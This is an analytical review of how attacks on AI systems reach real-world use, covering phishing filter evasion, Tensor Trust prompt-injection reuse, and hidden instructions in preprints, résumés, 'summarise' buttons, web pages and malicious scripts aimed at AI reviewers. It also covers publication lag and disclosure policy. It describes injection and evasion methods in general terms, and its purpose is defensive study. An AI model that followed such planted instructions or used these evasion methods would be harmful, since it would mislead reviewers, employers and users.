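According to OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), researchers at the security company Barracuda identified more than a million phishing emails that contained hidden, harmless text meant to get them past filters, including AI-based ones. The recipient doesn't see this text, so the sender can add as much as they like without making the message look odd.

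Barracuda sells email security, and the OECD entry is an AI-generated summary of its findings, so the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The million emails were padded with innocent words, but they may not all have got through. Still, this is the closest match in the public record between a large criminal campaign and an attack in the research literature. The criminals probably didn't get the idea from a paper, since padding is an obvious technique that spammers could find by trial and error.

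Attackers' use of language models to produce the emails on a large scale seems to be new. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that the main effort in an attack was building a tool that could produce many different attacks with no obvious features in common, rather than calculating an adversarial example. Attackers can avoid much of that effort by having a language model rewrite the padding for every message.

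### Proofpoint and the tax fraud

Proofpoint's spam filter added information about its verdict to the emails it processed. Researchers collected this information, used it to train a copy of the filter, and developed their attack on the copy before trying it on the real product. Of the eight cases, this one follows the research literature most closely, because transferring an attack from a copy to the original was already a standard method.

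But the people who reused the method were researchers, and they reported the weakness to Proofpoint. Raff and colleagues also doubt that the attack would have helped a spammer much, because other parts of Proofpoint's detection system were still working. The case is good evidence that a published method can work on a commercial product, but it provides little evidence about whether criminals use it.

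The fraud in China was a serious crime, but it did not involve the kind of attack that researchers in this field usually study. A government tax office used face recognition to check the identity of people who submitted invoices. Criminals obtained photographs of other people and used deepfakes to make the faces move and respond as a live person would. They then issued invoices under the stolen identities and took $77 million.

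The criminals did not need research on attacking face recognition. They could show the model the right face, so they did not have to calculate a change that would make it mistake one face for another. They did depend on research in a broader sense, since deepfake software grew out of published work on generating images. Raff and colleagues suggest that fingerprints would have made the fraud much harder, and that registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key would have been better still.

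| Case | Who carried it out | Role of published attack research |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance | Researchers | Rediscovered |
| Proofpoint | Researchers | Reused |
| Tax fraud | Criminals | Unnecessary |

### How players of a game reuse attacks

Incident reports rarely show where an attacker got a method. Tensor Trust, an online game that researchers released in 2023 to study prompt injection, recorded every attack and the account it targeted. Each player protects a virtual bank account by writing instructions for a language model. Other players can steal a share of the money by sending text that gets the model to reply "access granted". The account's owner can then read the full text of the attack, the model's reply and the result, but the records don't show whether owners read them.

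In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. For each attack a player received, the researchers chose up to five others that similar players had received in the previous 24 hours but this player had not. They then checked which of these attacks the player used against someone else within a week.

| Attack text | Reused within a week |
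|---|---|
| Broke the player's defence | 10.0% |
| Revealed the player's access code | 7.4% |
| Got a reply that began with "access granted" but continued, so it didn't count | 1.0% |
| Failed | 0.72% |
| Went only to other players | 0.03% |

Players could not read attacks on other people's accounts within the game, so the gap between the 10.0% and the 0.03% in the last row is less informative than the comparison between successful and failed attacks, both of which players could read. After adjusting for the text, the defence and the sender, Chen and colleagues found that success raised the chance of reuse by 7.3 percentage points.

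Of the successful attacks that players reused within two weeks, they reused 81% within a day. Of all reused texts, 64% matched the original character for character. The players also paid attention to results. An attack that got an encouraging reply but earned nothing was hardly more popular than one that failed outright.

In 8.9% of the attacks analysed, the player had received the text before first using it. These copied attacks accounted for 23.2% of the successful hijacks, in which the model granted access directly. They succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts that the attacker was the first to use. Players mainly copied attacks that had already worked, whereas most new attacks fail, so the difference doesn't mean that copying makes people better attackers.

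Receiving an attack rarely led a player to start attacking. Only 77 of the 3,244 players who attacked others had received an attack before making their first, and six of them reused a text they had received in that first attack. Reuse was concentrated among players who already attacked often. Success raised the chance of reuse by 17.4 percentage points for players who had made at least 50 attacks in the previous week, compared with 0.4 points for those who had made none.

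Players also repaired their defences after successful attacks. Owners of hijacked accounts who returned to the game within a week changed their defence in 78% of cases. The success rate of similar attacks then fell by 24.5 percentage points more against them than against other players over the same period. This estimate is based on only 203 hijacks.

### How far the game generalises

Tensor Trust differs from crime in several ways, most of which make copying easier. The rules allow and reward attacks, the money is virtual, and the players joined because the subject interested them. The language models date from 2023. Every player is both attacker and defender, whereas a bank that receives a phishing email doesn't send it on to other banks. Copying by victims is therefore probably much less important outside the game.

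The game players' preference for attacks that have worked is more likely to carry over to people who read papers, at least for text attacks. Anyone can copy a prompt, and someone with several to choose from has good reason to start with one that has worked before. A paper that prints a successful prompt gives readers much the same information as the game's attack history gives players. But a player knows that the attack beat a defence in the same game, while a result that a reader finds for one model may not hold for another.

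Real attackers may also find it harder than players do to learn what worked. The game displays the result of every attack, whereas systems such as Facebook's spam filter give delayed and unclear feedback. The game offers no evidence about attacks that take work to adapt, such as malware evasion. Chen and colleagues studied how players copied each other, not whether players read research.

### From "not observed" to "not used"

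Researchers still repeat the claim that attackers don't use gradients, but the evidence for it is dated. In May 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy cited an older paper by Apruzzese and colleagues to support the statement that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. The citation adds no new evidence, and nobody knows how many such attacks investigators would have noticed.

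An attack has to pass through several stages before it appears in the public record. The victim has to notice it, someone has to work out the method, and the victim has to publish the details. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts to evade AI models and use a published gradient method in 50 of them. If victims notice 20% of attacks, investigators identify the method in 10% of those, and victims publish 10% of the identified cases, the expected number of public reports is

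50 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1.

These rates are invented, but if the real ones were similar, the public record would probably contain no cases even though criminals were using the method regularly. Simple tricks are more likely to appear in the record because an investigator can recognise a blurred logo at a glance. The record therefore probably overstates how much more common they are than this method.

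Working out which method an attacker used may be the hardest stage. Nasr and colleagues, who studied Gmail's file-type detector, point out that an attacker could run much the same search as their gradient-based attack by trying random changes and keeping the ones that work best. The altered file might look similar either way. An investigator with only the file would struggle to tell whether the attacker had computed gradients, and even knowing this wouldn't show whether the attacker got the idea from a paper.

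Public collections of incidents are small and lack detail. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* lists only 32 AI security incidents, even after combining earlier reports with newly collected ones. The reports often omit crucial information about the company and its AI system, which makes it hard to study the attackers' motives. In 2020, the research firm Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022. Even with heavy under-reporting, 32 known incidents give little support to that forecast.

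A better reason to think gradient attacks are rare is that attackers have easier options. Malware authors can use ready-made packing tools, which disguise a program's contents and, according to Raff and colleagues, get past modern antivirus software without any machine learning. Phishers can blur a logo. As long as such methods work, a criminal has little reason to build a proxy model. This argument doesn't depend on victims noticing and reporting every attack.

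This argument depends on how much time and money each kind of attack takes, which can change. Most of the evidence on phishing is from 2021 to 2023, before AI agents could rebuild a published attack in half an hour. Raff and colleagues themselves expect that attacks on the models will eventually become the easiest way in if companies improve only their ordinary security. The argument is also weaker for language models, where a published attack may be a piece of text that anyone can easily copy. Some of those attacks are also easier to observe, because researchers can scan public web pages for hidden instructions.

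A company can get better evidence about its own system by checking a random sample of the inputs its model accepted, including those it accepted with high confidence. If careful reviewers examine 300 accepted emails and find no attacks, the company can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 1% of accepted emails. This would catch the successful evasions missing from the phishing study, provided the reviewers can recognise a malicious email. They may still be unable to tell how the attacker made it.

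## How long published attacks take to reach real use

*Publication lag* is the time from an attack's first publication to its first observed operational use. Knowing the usual lag would help defenders judge how soon to prepare for a newly published attack. For most attacks on AI models, nobody has reported any operational use, so the lag can't yet be measured. Indirect prompt injection is one of the few exceptions, because attackers often leave the hidden instructions on public pages, where researchers can find and date them.

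### What the lag consists of

An attacker who starts from a paper has to obtain working code and then adapt it to the target. They also need a target worth attacking, which may not exist when the paper comes out. Waiting for a target can overlap with the other two steps, so the shortest possible lag is

L = max(C + A, W),

where C is the time needed to obtain the code, A is the time needed to adapt it, and W is the time from publication until a worthwhile target exists.

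Suppose that after a paper is published, getting working attack code takes one month, adapting it takes two more, and worthwhile targets appear after 30 months. The lag is 30 months, even if an AI agent does the first two steps in a day. If worthwhile targets are already common when the paper appears, the agent shortens the lag from three months to a day. Agents that rebuild attacks quickly therefore make the most difference for products that are already worth attacking.

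The three times vary widely between attacks. For a prompt injection, C can be close to zero because a paper may print the injection text, and A may be an afternoon spent rewording it. Malware evasion takes longer to adapt because the altered file still has to run and the attacker may need a proxy model. W depends on what the target can do, such as whether an assistant can send email or make payments.

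Real lags can be longer than this minimum. Criminals may not hear of the paper, or may have an easier method that still works. The lag's end date is also uncertain, because investigators often know when they found an attack but not when it began.

### Why average lags mislead

An average lag between publication and use covers only the attacks that criminals took up. Suppose researchers published ten attacks in January 2023, and three came into use after 6, 12 and 18 months. An analyst who averages these in January 2026 would report a lag of 12 months. That figure leaves out the other seven attacks, which have gone unused for 36 months, and some may never be used. It would be more accurate to report that three in ten came into use within three years.

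Statisticians call the seven unused attacks *censored* observations, meaning the analyst knows only a lower limit for each lag. Leaving them out makes attackers look faster than they are.

Averaging only the attacks already in use can create a false trend. Suppose half of all attacks come into use 6 months after publication and the other half after 30. In January 2026, an analyst looks at attacks published in January 2022, sees both groups, and calculates an average of 18 months. For attacks published in January 2025, only the fast group has appeared, so the average is 6 months. Attackers seem to have become three times faster, although their behaviour hasn't changed. A fair comparison would use the same follow-up period for both years, for example by comparing the share of attacks that came into use within 12 months.

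Undetected attacks bias the figures in the other direction. If victims miss the first uses of a method, it appears to have taken longer to reach real use than it did, or never to have been used.

Some lags have no clear meaning because attackers used the trick before researchers wrote about it. Phishers were distorting text in images long before anyone studied how this affects machine learning detectors. Even when the paper came first, that doesn't prove the attackers read it.

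### Hidden instructions in preprints, buttons and résumés

In 2022, researchers described prompt injection mainly as something a user types into a chatbot. *Not what you've signed up for*, which first appeared in February 2023, examines the indirect form, where the instructions are in content that the AI reads. In one experiment, they were in the middle of a Wikipedia article that an AI search tool read. Other experiments sabotaged search results or hid instructions in an image. February 2023 is therefore a reasonable date from which to measure the lag between publication and real use.

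In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding instructions in their arXiv papers to influence reviewers who used AI. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examines 18 such manuscripts. The instructions ranged from a simple demand for a positive review to a detailed scheme for evaluating the paper.

One defence of the practice was that the instructions were a trap for reviewers who used AI improperly. According to the analysis, this defence fails because the instructions consistently favoured the authors. A trap could have used a harmless instruction, such as one to include an unusual word in the review. Some authors may have copied the text without much thought, while others probably planned the manipulation. More than 18 manuscripts may have contained such instructions, since authors could remove them after review.

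These authors were researchers, so they were more likely than most people to have read about prompt injection. But they had little reason to use it until reviewers began pasting manuscripts into chatbots. That probably explains the delay of up to 29 months better than any technical difficulty does.

Companies have used a related trick to promote themselves. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that it had found 50 different prompts from 31 companies during 60 days of checking AI-related links in emails. The companies had placed the prompts behind buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. Clicking a button opens the user's AI assistant with the prompt already filled in. Along with the request for a summary, the prompt contains an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, which could influence the assistant's answers in later conversations.

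This differs slightly from indirect prompt injection because the text reaches the model as the user's own request, not as part of a page it reads. The user still doesn't know what the request contains unless they inspect the link.

All the cases involved real businesses, one of them a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools designed for it, including website plugins advertised by their makers as a way to get cited by AI assistants. A company could start by installing a plugin, without reading any research. Microsoft does not report how many of the 50 prompts succeeded. Their effect varied between assistants and changed over time. In several cases, Microsoft's own assistant no longer showed behaviour that people had reported earlier.

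Job applicants have also hidden instructions in their résumés. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, May 2026) is the first systematic study of the practice. According to the law firm Mintz (2026), a study of nearly 200,000 real résumés found hidden instructions in about 1% of them.

Videos on TikTok and YouTube teach applicants to hide text in their resumes, and free templates generate the text, according to Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*. Some applicants may have used a template without knowing it contained hidden text. The researchers chose not to test whether the hidden instructions improved anyone's chances.

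Other figures are higher because they count all hidden text, including keywords as well as instructions. The staffing company ManpowerGroup told The Independent that it had detected hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scanned with a new AI system. Fortune (2024) reported that applicants had for years been adding keywords in tiny white letters to get past screening software that looked for words from the job advertisement. Once employers adopted language models, applicants only had to replace the keywords with instructions, which many could have thought of without reading a paper.

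The benefit may also shrink as more applicants use the trick. Employers compare applicants, so if hidden text raised every score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied cases with one manipulated résumé and with several.

### What scans of the web found

Preprints and résumés show what particular groups do, while *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) covers the web more widely. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other harmless uses. This left 9,676 pages with instructions for AI systems, or about eight per million addresses searched.

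The full collection, including results from two other search services, contained 15,387 injections. The most common aim, found in 8,894 of them, was to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. Other aims were to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material (4,093) and to promote a product, website or person (1,521). Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system's internal instructions. These counts overlap because some injections had several aims. Site owners placed 78% of the injections themselves, often to interfere with programs that collect their content.

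The Internet Archive had copies of 8,620 of the pages from about a year earlier, and 5,672 of those copies (65.8%) already contained an injection. So thousands of pages carried injections by October 2024, 20 months after the first paper.

The share was 77.3% in copies from six months before October 2025 and 93.1% in copies from three months before. It could have risen this way even if the total number of injections had stayed constant, because the researchers started with pages that had an injection in October 2025 and could not see pages whose owners had already removed one.

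The injections rarely worked when the team tested 100 of them on 13 models in four page formats, a total of 5,200 attempts. The models were supposed to summarise the page, but they followed the injected instruction in 81 attempts (1.6%). The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. The test did not cover agents that can send messages or run commands.

In April 2026, Google published its own scan of monthly Common Crawl editions, each containing 2–3 billion pages. Google searched for well-known injection phrases, had its Gemini model judge the purpose of each match, and had people check the results. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion or attempts to keep AI systems away. A small number tried to steal data or delete files, and many of these looked like experiments or jokes by individual site owners.

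Malicious cases increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate they would triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3), but two points in time are too few to establish a trend. Google also gives no counts, so it is hard to judge whether the increase is meaningful. It could easily be chance if the number of pages rose from 25 to 33, but not if it rose from 2,500 to 3,300.

Google found no significant use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted this research on a large scale. The prompts had been public for about 2 to 13 months, which is too short to show that attackers will ignore them.

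Both scans are also more likely to find crude attacks, because they start by searching for familiar phrases. They would probably miss an attacker who avoided those phrases or showed the instructions only to a particular company's AI agent. They also miss most social media and pages behind a login. The scans are therefore good evidence that simple injections are common, but weaker evidence that advanced ones are rare.

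### Signs of more organised use

The security company Forcepoint interpreted similar evidence differently. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by its researcher Mayur Sewani, describes ten live web pages, including one with text meant to make an AI agent send a $5,000 payment. Sewani found similar text on several websites and took this as a sign of organised tools.

Khodayari and colleagues also found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they found. This repetition shows that people copy from each other or from a common source, but that source could be a criminal toolkit, a marketing plugin or a popular joke. The most common template asks for random numbers, which would be of little use to a thief.

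Sewani's ten cases are also mixed. One contains language from hacking contests and may be part of a puzzle, and another asks the AI to write a poem. He documents the instructions on the pages but no case of anyone losing money or files. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two companies' reports and notes that neither found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

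The internet company Cloudflare has clearer evidence of someone using hidden instructions to get past a defence. It runs customers' scripts on its network and uses language models to look for abuse. In March 2026 it found scripts for disguising internet traffic that contained thousands of lines of comments, in several languages, telling AI reviewers that the code was harmless. It published the details in April (Cloudflare, 2026).

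Cloudflare then added similar comments to 100 scripts it already knew to be malicious or abusive and tested seven models. With 20 comments, its three most capable models detected the scripts as often as before or slightly more often. With 1,000 comments, their detection rates rose by 7 to 13 percentage points. One cheaper model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67% with 20 comments. Adding many reassuring comments, as the real attackers had done, mostly made the capable models more likely to detect a script.

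The models detected malicious code less often when comments made up a tiny part of the file, but file size may explain much of this. A few comments make up a tiny part of a file only if the file is large, and the models missed most of the malicious code in the largest files even without comments.

The Cloudflare case appears to meet MITRE's definition of "Realized", since someone used the technique against a working system for their own purposes. But ATLAS still labels indirect prompt injection "Demonstrated" in release 2026.07. A catalogue can therefore lag behind public evidence and make attacks look slower to reach real use than they are.

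### How long the lag was

The table shows the time from the first paper on indirect prompt injection to each kind of use. These figures are upper limits, because each kind of use must have started before anyone found or reported it.

| Date of evidence | Use | Months after February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Instructions on web pages, mostly from site owners | 20 |
| July 2025 | Hidden instructions in preprints | 29 |
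| February 2026 | Promotional prompts behind "summarise" buttons | 36 |
| March 2026 | Messages to AI reviewers in abusive scripts | 37 |
| May 2026 | Hidden instructions in résumés | 39 |

The lag depends on what counts as real use. It was at most 20 months if a site owner's attempt to disrupt a data-collecting program counts, and at most 29 months if the measure is authors trying to get better reviews. No large-scale data theft using published prompts had been found when Google's scan finished in February 2026, so the lag for that use was still unknown.

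The order also fits the idea that attackers were waiting for worthwhile targets. The attack text was always easy to write, and people first used it where AI systems were already reading their content. Theft requires an agent that has access to something valuable and reliably follows the attacker's instructions. Google similarly argues that earlier AI systems often failed to carry out malicious actions even after an attack had succeeded. It expects attacks to increase as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

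### Which hacking tools criminals adopted

Ordinary computer security has a longer record of criminals reusing researchers' work. In 2020 Paul Litvak, of the security company Intezer, studied open-source tools that researchers had released for testing computers and networks. *The OST map* describes how he compiled the tools with many settings, extracted patterns from the resulting code, and searched for these patterns in a database of millions of malware samples.

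ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) puts the number of tools at 129. The Daily Swig (2020) puts it at 109, made up of 80 projects checked for reused code and 29 added from security companies' reports. Both articles report wide adoption by ordinary criminals and government-backed groups.

Attackers most often adopted memory injection libraries and remote access tools. Memory injection libraries place code directly in a computer's memory, where security software may have more trouble finding it. Remote access tools let an attacker control a computer from elsewhere. Both are useful in many kinds of attack, so a group can reuse them against many victims.

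Tools for stealing passwords were less popular. Litvak thought this was because criminals could already get better ones on underground forums. Attackers also rarely used tools that required deeper understanding, even powerful ones. Litvak suggested that researchers who release attack tools could make them more complex to discourage misuse, or include unusual values that help defenders recognise them.

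Some groups copied code they barely understood and left identifying text in it, while others customised the tools or built them into their own software. Skilled groups sometimes also used public tools to make their attacks harder to trace. Turla, a hacking group that Litvak discussed with The Daily Swig, used a common testing tool for its first attempt to get into a network, so if the attempt failed, investigators found only software that anyone could have used.

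The little that is known about attacks on AI fits this pattern. People have adopted hidden instructions, which are easy to copy and work in many settings. Gradient-based attacks take more understanding and have to fit a particular model, and nobody has shown that criminals use them. Based on Litvak's findings, a simple command-line interface could matter more to criminals than a stronger attack.

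The comparison has limits. Litvak chose leading projects, so the adoption rate for all public hacking tools is probably lower. His map shows which groups used which tools, but not how long after each tool's release criminals first used it. His method would also be hard to apply to gradient-based attacks on AI, because an attack library leaves only changed pixels in an image, whereas malware that includes a public library contains recognisable pieces of its code.

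### Software flaws and weaknesses of a model class

Investigators can measure the time from a software flaw's disclosure to its first known exploitation. This is easier than for an attack on a class of AI models because each software flaw usually has an identifier, an affected version and a disclosure date. The lag can be very short, since attackers can find the flaw by comparing the code before and after a software update. It can even be negative if criminals found the flaw before the developer did.

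Average times to exploitation are biased, as other lags are, if they include only flaws that someone exploited. A short average would show that those flaws were exploited quickly, but not what happens to a typical flaw. Applying such an average to AI papers would also be a mistake, because a paper may describe an attack on a research model that no company uses.

Developers also repair the problem differently. A software developer can often correct the faulty code once and send the same update to every customer. Customers who install the update are safe from that flaw, though some take months to install it.

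Indirect prompt injection works because, as Khodayari and colleagues explain, many applications combine the developer's instructions and outside content in one stretch of text, and the model can't reliably tell them apart. A filter that blocks one prompt may miss a reworded version. A new model can have the same weakness, because its developer still trains it to follow instructions in ordinary language.

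However, comparing a single software flaw with a whole class of attacks is unfair to AI developers. SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into ordinary input, is a closer match, and it has also persisted for decades across many products. Programmers can dependably prevent it by sending commands and data to the database separately, but language models don't yet have an equally dependable way to separate the two.

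Developers can still reduce the risk. Microsoft's fixes stopped some reported behaviours, and larger models in Khodayari and colleagues' test followed fewer injections than small ones. A company can also limit the damage by requiring approval before an assistant makes payments. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed or less harmful, whereas a software patch can remove a particular flaw completely.

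### How first use and repair determine exposure

A short publication lag is dangerous only if attackers start before defenders finish the repair. If L is the lag and R is the time from publication to a complete repair, a product is exposed to attacks for

max(0, R − L).

The table applies this to four invented cases, all with publication on 1 March 2024.

| Case | First use | Repair | Lag | Exposure |
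|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw, quick attack | 6 March 2024 | 20 March 2024 | 5 days | 14 days |
| Software flaw, attackers found it first | 1 February 2024 | 20 March 2024 | −29 days | 48 days |
| Model weakness, slow repair | 1 March 2025 | 1 March 2026 | 365 days | 365 days |
| Model weakness, early redesign | 1 March 2025 | 1 February 2025 | 365 days | None |

Attackers take 73 times as long to begin in the third case as in the first, yet the product is exposed for 26 times as long because the company doesn't use the year it has to prepare. In the fourth case, the attack reaches real use on the same day, but the company has already redesigned its product.

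A partial repair interrupts a product's exposure only until attackers get around it. Suppose the company in the third case blocks the original prompt on 1 April 2025, and attackers find wording that gets past the block on 1 May. The product is safe from known attacks for those 30 days, so its exposure falls from 365 days to 335. Treating the April block as a permanent fix would give a count of only 31 days.

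The effect of faster attackers depends on when defenders start repairs. If repairs take 12 months, a company that starts when the paper appears is exposed for 2 months if the first attack comes 10 months after publication, and for 8 months if it comes after 4. A company that waits for the first attack before starting repairs is exposed for 12 months in both cases.

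## Publishing attacks and defending against published ones

A company can fix a weakness before criminals exploit it only if it learns about the attack first, often from a published paper. The same paper may also save criminals work. Researchers who find an attack therefore have to decide what to publish, when to publish it, and who should see it first.

### The case for publishing

The simplest argument for publishing attacks, which Carlini (2024) gives in *Why I attack*, is that nobody can fix a weakness they don't know about. A private message to the developer may be enough for a single mistake, but if it is the first example of a new type of mistake, other developers may be making it too, and publication is the way to reach them. In his first research project, Carlini helped find flaws in more than half of the browser extensions he studied. The team let the developers fix the flaws, then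 published the work so that others could avoid the same mistakes.

Attackers may also find a weakness without help. Carlini and others worked out how to copy part of a language model through its public interface, and a second group independently published the same attack a week later. If neither group had published, the next person to find the attack might have used it.

Published attacks also expose defences that don't work. A defence paper typically claims that a method withstood every attack its authors tried, but Zhang points out that such claims are hard to verify and that later attacks can overturn them. According to Carlini, no standard test can establish whether a defence works, because each defence has to be tested with an attack designed to break it. Few researchers develop such attacks. Carlini says he has co-authored more attacks on defences against adversarial examples than the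 rest of the field combined.

Attack papers can be wrong too, and released code helps other researchers correct them.

### The case for restraint

Attackers can use a published implementation of an attack instead of developing their own. Defenders benefit from the publication only if they can act on it, and they have no good remedy for many weaknesses of AI models. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe slow progress over a decade even on "toy" problems, such as making a model resist small changes to its input. They argue that the field's move to large language models has made progress harder.

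Many attack papers also teach defenders little. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando complains that jailbreak researchers now compete for slightly higher scores. A typical paper takes a known trick, such as wrapping a harmful request in a fictional story, and finds a variation that works 5% more often on models already known to be vulnerable. Rando objects to the wasted effort, but his complaint also gives a reason not to publish such papers, since they improve an attacker's tool without showing developers a new weakness. He would still welcome papers that reveal a new kind of weakness or break a defence whose makers claim it is robust.

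The full post, ICLR Blogposts' *do not write jailbreak papers*, includes replies from colleagues, some of whom argued that even minor papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees but thinks researchers should choose more promising problems when they can.

Zhang blames how the field rewards researchers. They can often demonstrate an attack in a university laboratory, while a working defence may require new hardware or changes to a company's production system. Among the works cited in overview papers, Zhang counted 3.5 attack papers for every defence paper at USENIX Security, while defence papers were slightly more common at NeurIPS. Zhang calls for more reward for defences, but not for fewer attack papers.

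### When publication helps defenders more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) suggest weighing these arguments by asking how much a publication adds to what attackers and defenders could have done without it.

Attackers gain little from a published attack if they would have discovered it themselves or learned it from other criminals. They also gain little if they can't use it, because they never read the paper, don't understand it, or lack something else the attack needs. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the research but not to have made the discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Releasing code extends the zone to less skilled people.

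Like attackers, defenders gain only from knowledge that is new to them and that they can use. According to the analysis, their gain also depends on how many people will start working on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it.

Software flaws do well on the last two, since patches are usually quick to write and distribute. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast them with a flaw in locks. A 2003 paper showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building.

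They tentatively conclude that publication makes security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Most of their examples involve people using AI to deceive others. In one, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. This kind of attack exploits people's trust in familiar voices, which developers can't fix with a software patch.

Their conclusion doesn't carry over directly to attacks on AI models, because these attacks exploit a weakness in a product. If the model runs on the owner's servers, the owner can change it for every user at once, so the weakness is similar to an ordinary software flaw. Indirect prompt injection is more like the master key, because it has no complete remedy yet.

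*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) applies the same conclusion, that openness helps attackers more in AI than in ordinary software, to the release of whole models. It presents this conclusion as tentative because the balance between attack and defense depends on the model, its use and which parts the developer releases.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that there is less reason to publish a weakness if nobody can fix it. Carlini's essay, which doesn't discuss their analysis, gives the opposite advice. He argues that researchers should give developers time if a fix is possible and publish immediately if it isn't, because a delay would protect no one and more people would come to rely on the broken system.

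Much of this disagreement depends on whether people can stop using the system. As a student at Berkeley, Carlini found a flaw that would have let him change other students' enrolment. Nobody who had built the software was left at the university, and students had to use it, so he kept the flaw to himself for four years. A company that learns of a weakness in an AI email assistant can decide not to buy it, but a job applicant usually can't avoid an employer's AI screening system, so an early warning helps the applicant less.

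Shevlane and Dafoe reject an argument researchers sometimes make, that publishing does no harm because another group would soon publish the same thing. They suggest asking what decision the whole field should make. They do count the chance that attackers will find the method themselves, so their objection doesn't apply to that part of Carlini's case for publishing the model-copying attack.

### Four ways to release an attack

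Researchers can release an attack in full, publish a paper without the code, limit access to vetted researchers, or use *coordinated disclosure*, which means telling the affected developer first and publishing after an agreed time.

| Choice | Most useful when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Nobody can fix the weakness, but users can avoid it | Attackers can start the same day |
| Coordinated disclosure | One developer can fix it | The developer may not respond |
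| Paper without code | The attack is hard to program | Other researchers can't easily check the results |
| Access for vetted researchers | A small group needs the code for defence | Someone has to do the vetting, and copies can leak |

Some researchers release their attacks in full. AdvAD, a 2025 attack on image classifiers, came with code. Carlini's attack on Glaze is a more contested case. Glaze adds faint noise to artists' pictures so that AI models trained on them perform badly, and in 2024 Carlini and his co-authors showed how to remove it. They sent the Glaze team a draft to check for errors but did not wait for an improved version of Glaze, because it couldn't have protected pictures that were already online.

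Publishing the attack also helped anyone who had already downloaded the protected pictures. Carlini answers that these people only had to keep the files until somebody broke the tool. His account is one side of a public dispute with Ben Zhao, whose research group developed Glaze.

*Coordinated disclosure.* When Carlini and his colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data, they gave OpenAI 90 days to fix the flaw before they published. In 2024, they presented a poisoning attack on image datasets that are lists of web addresses, a few of which had expired. For less than $100, an attacker could buy expired addresses and put malicious pictures there for the next company that downloaded the dataset. The researchers warned the datasets' owners, who added checks for altered files before the paper came out.

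*Paper without code.* The best-documented AI case of partial publication involves a model, not attack code. In February 2019, OpenAI described its language model GPT-2 but withheld the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that partial publication was futile. When an attack paper lacks code, readers often can't tell whether the authors withheld it for safety or just never cleaned it up.

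*Access for vetted researchers.* The clearest case is again a 2019 model, Grover, which a University of Washington team designed to write fake news so that researchers could study how to detect it. The team published the code for building Grover, but for several months researchers had to email them to get the parameters of the larger version. After that, anyone could download them.

None of these cases shows how much harm the delay prevented, since nobody knows what criminals would have done with earlier access.

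### What conferences and AI companies require

USENIX lets authors at its 2026 security conference withhold material so that nobody can use an attack before defences are in place. This wording suits a temporary delay but gives little guidance on a weakness for which no defence is expected.

The rules for the 2027 conference, whose first submission deadline was in August 2026, are broader. They list "adversarial risk" as a reason to withhold material, without mentioning deployed defences. USENIX asks authors to give reviewers the withheld code in confidence if possible, which is a limited form of vetted access. It no longer requires an appendix on ethics, but it strongly encourages one and can still reject a paper on ethical grounds.

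Authors whose papers USENIX accepts in the first round can also ask it to delay publication until the conference opens on 11 August 2027, almost seven months after the final version is due. OpenAI had less than half that time to repair ChatGPT. In 2026, ACM CCS, another leading security conference, also requires authors to explain why they withheld material and accepts concerns about responsible disclosure as a reason.

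Coordinated disclosure also depends on the company that receives the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned problems specific to AI. Large model developers did better, and only 8% of model providers had no channel.

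Companies whose policies mention AI are much more likely to accept reports of some attacks than others. Of those whose policies cover model stealing, 9 out of 10 accept reports about it, compared with 10 out of 14 for prompt injection and only 3 out of 11 for jailbreaks. Google's policy excludes jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session and partly because a complete fix may be impossible. OpenAI also says some problems "cannot be fixed directly".

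Some companies with these exclusions pay no reward for such reports but still accept them through a separate channel. In its policy, Anthropic asks for reports on any safety concern about its Claude models. The study covers policies up to August 2025, but companies revise them often. At least 20 made AI-related changes in 2024.

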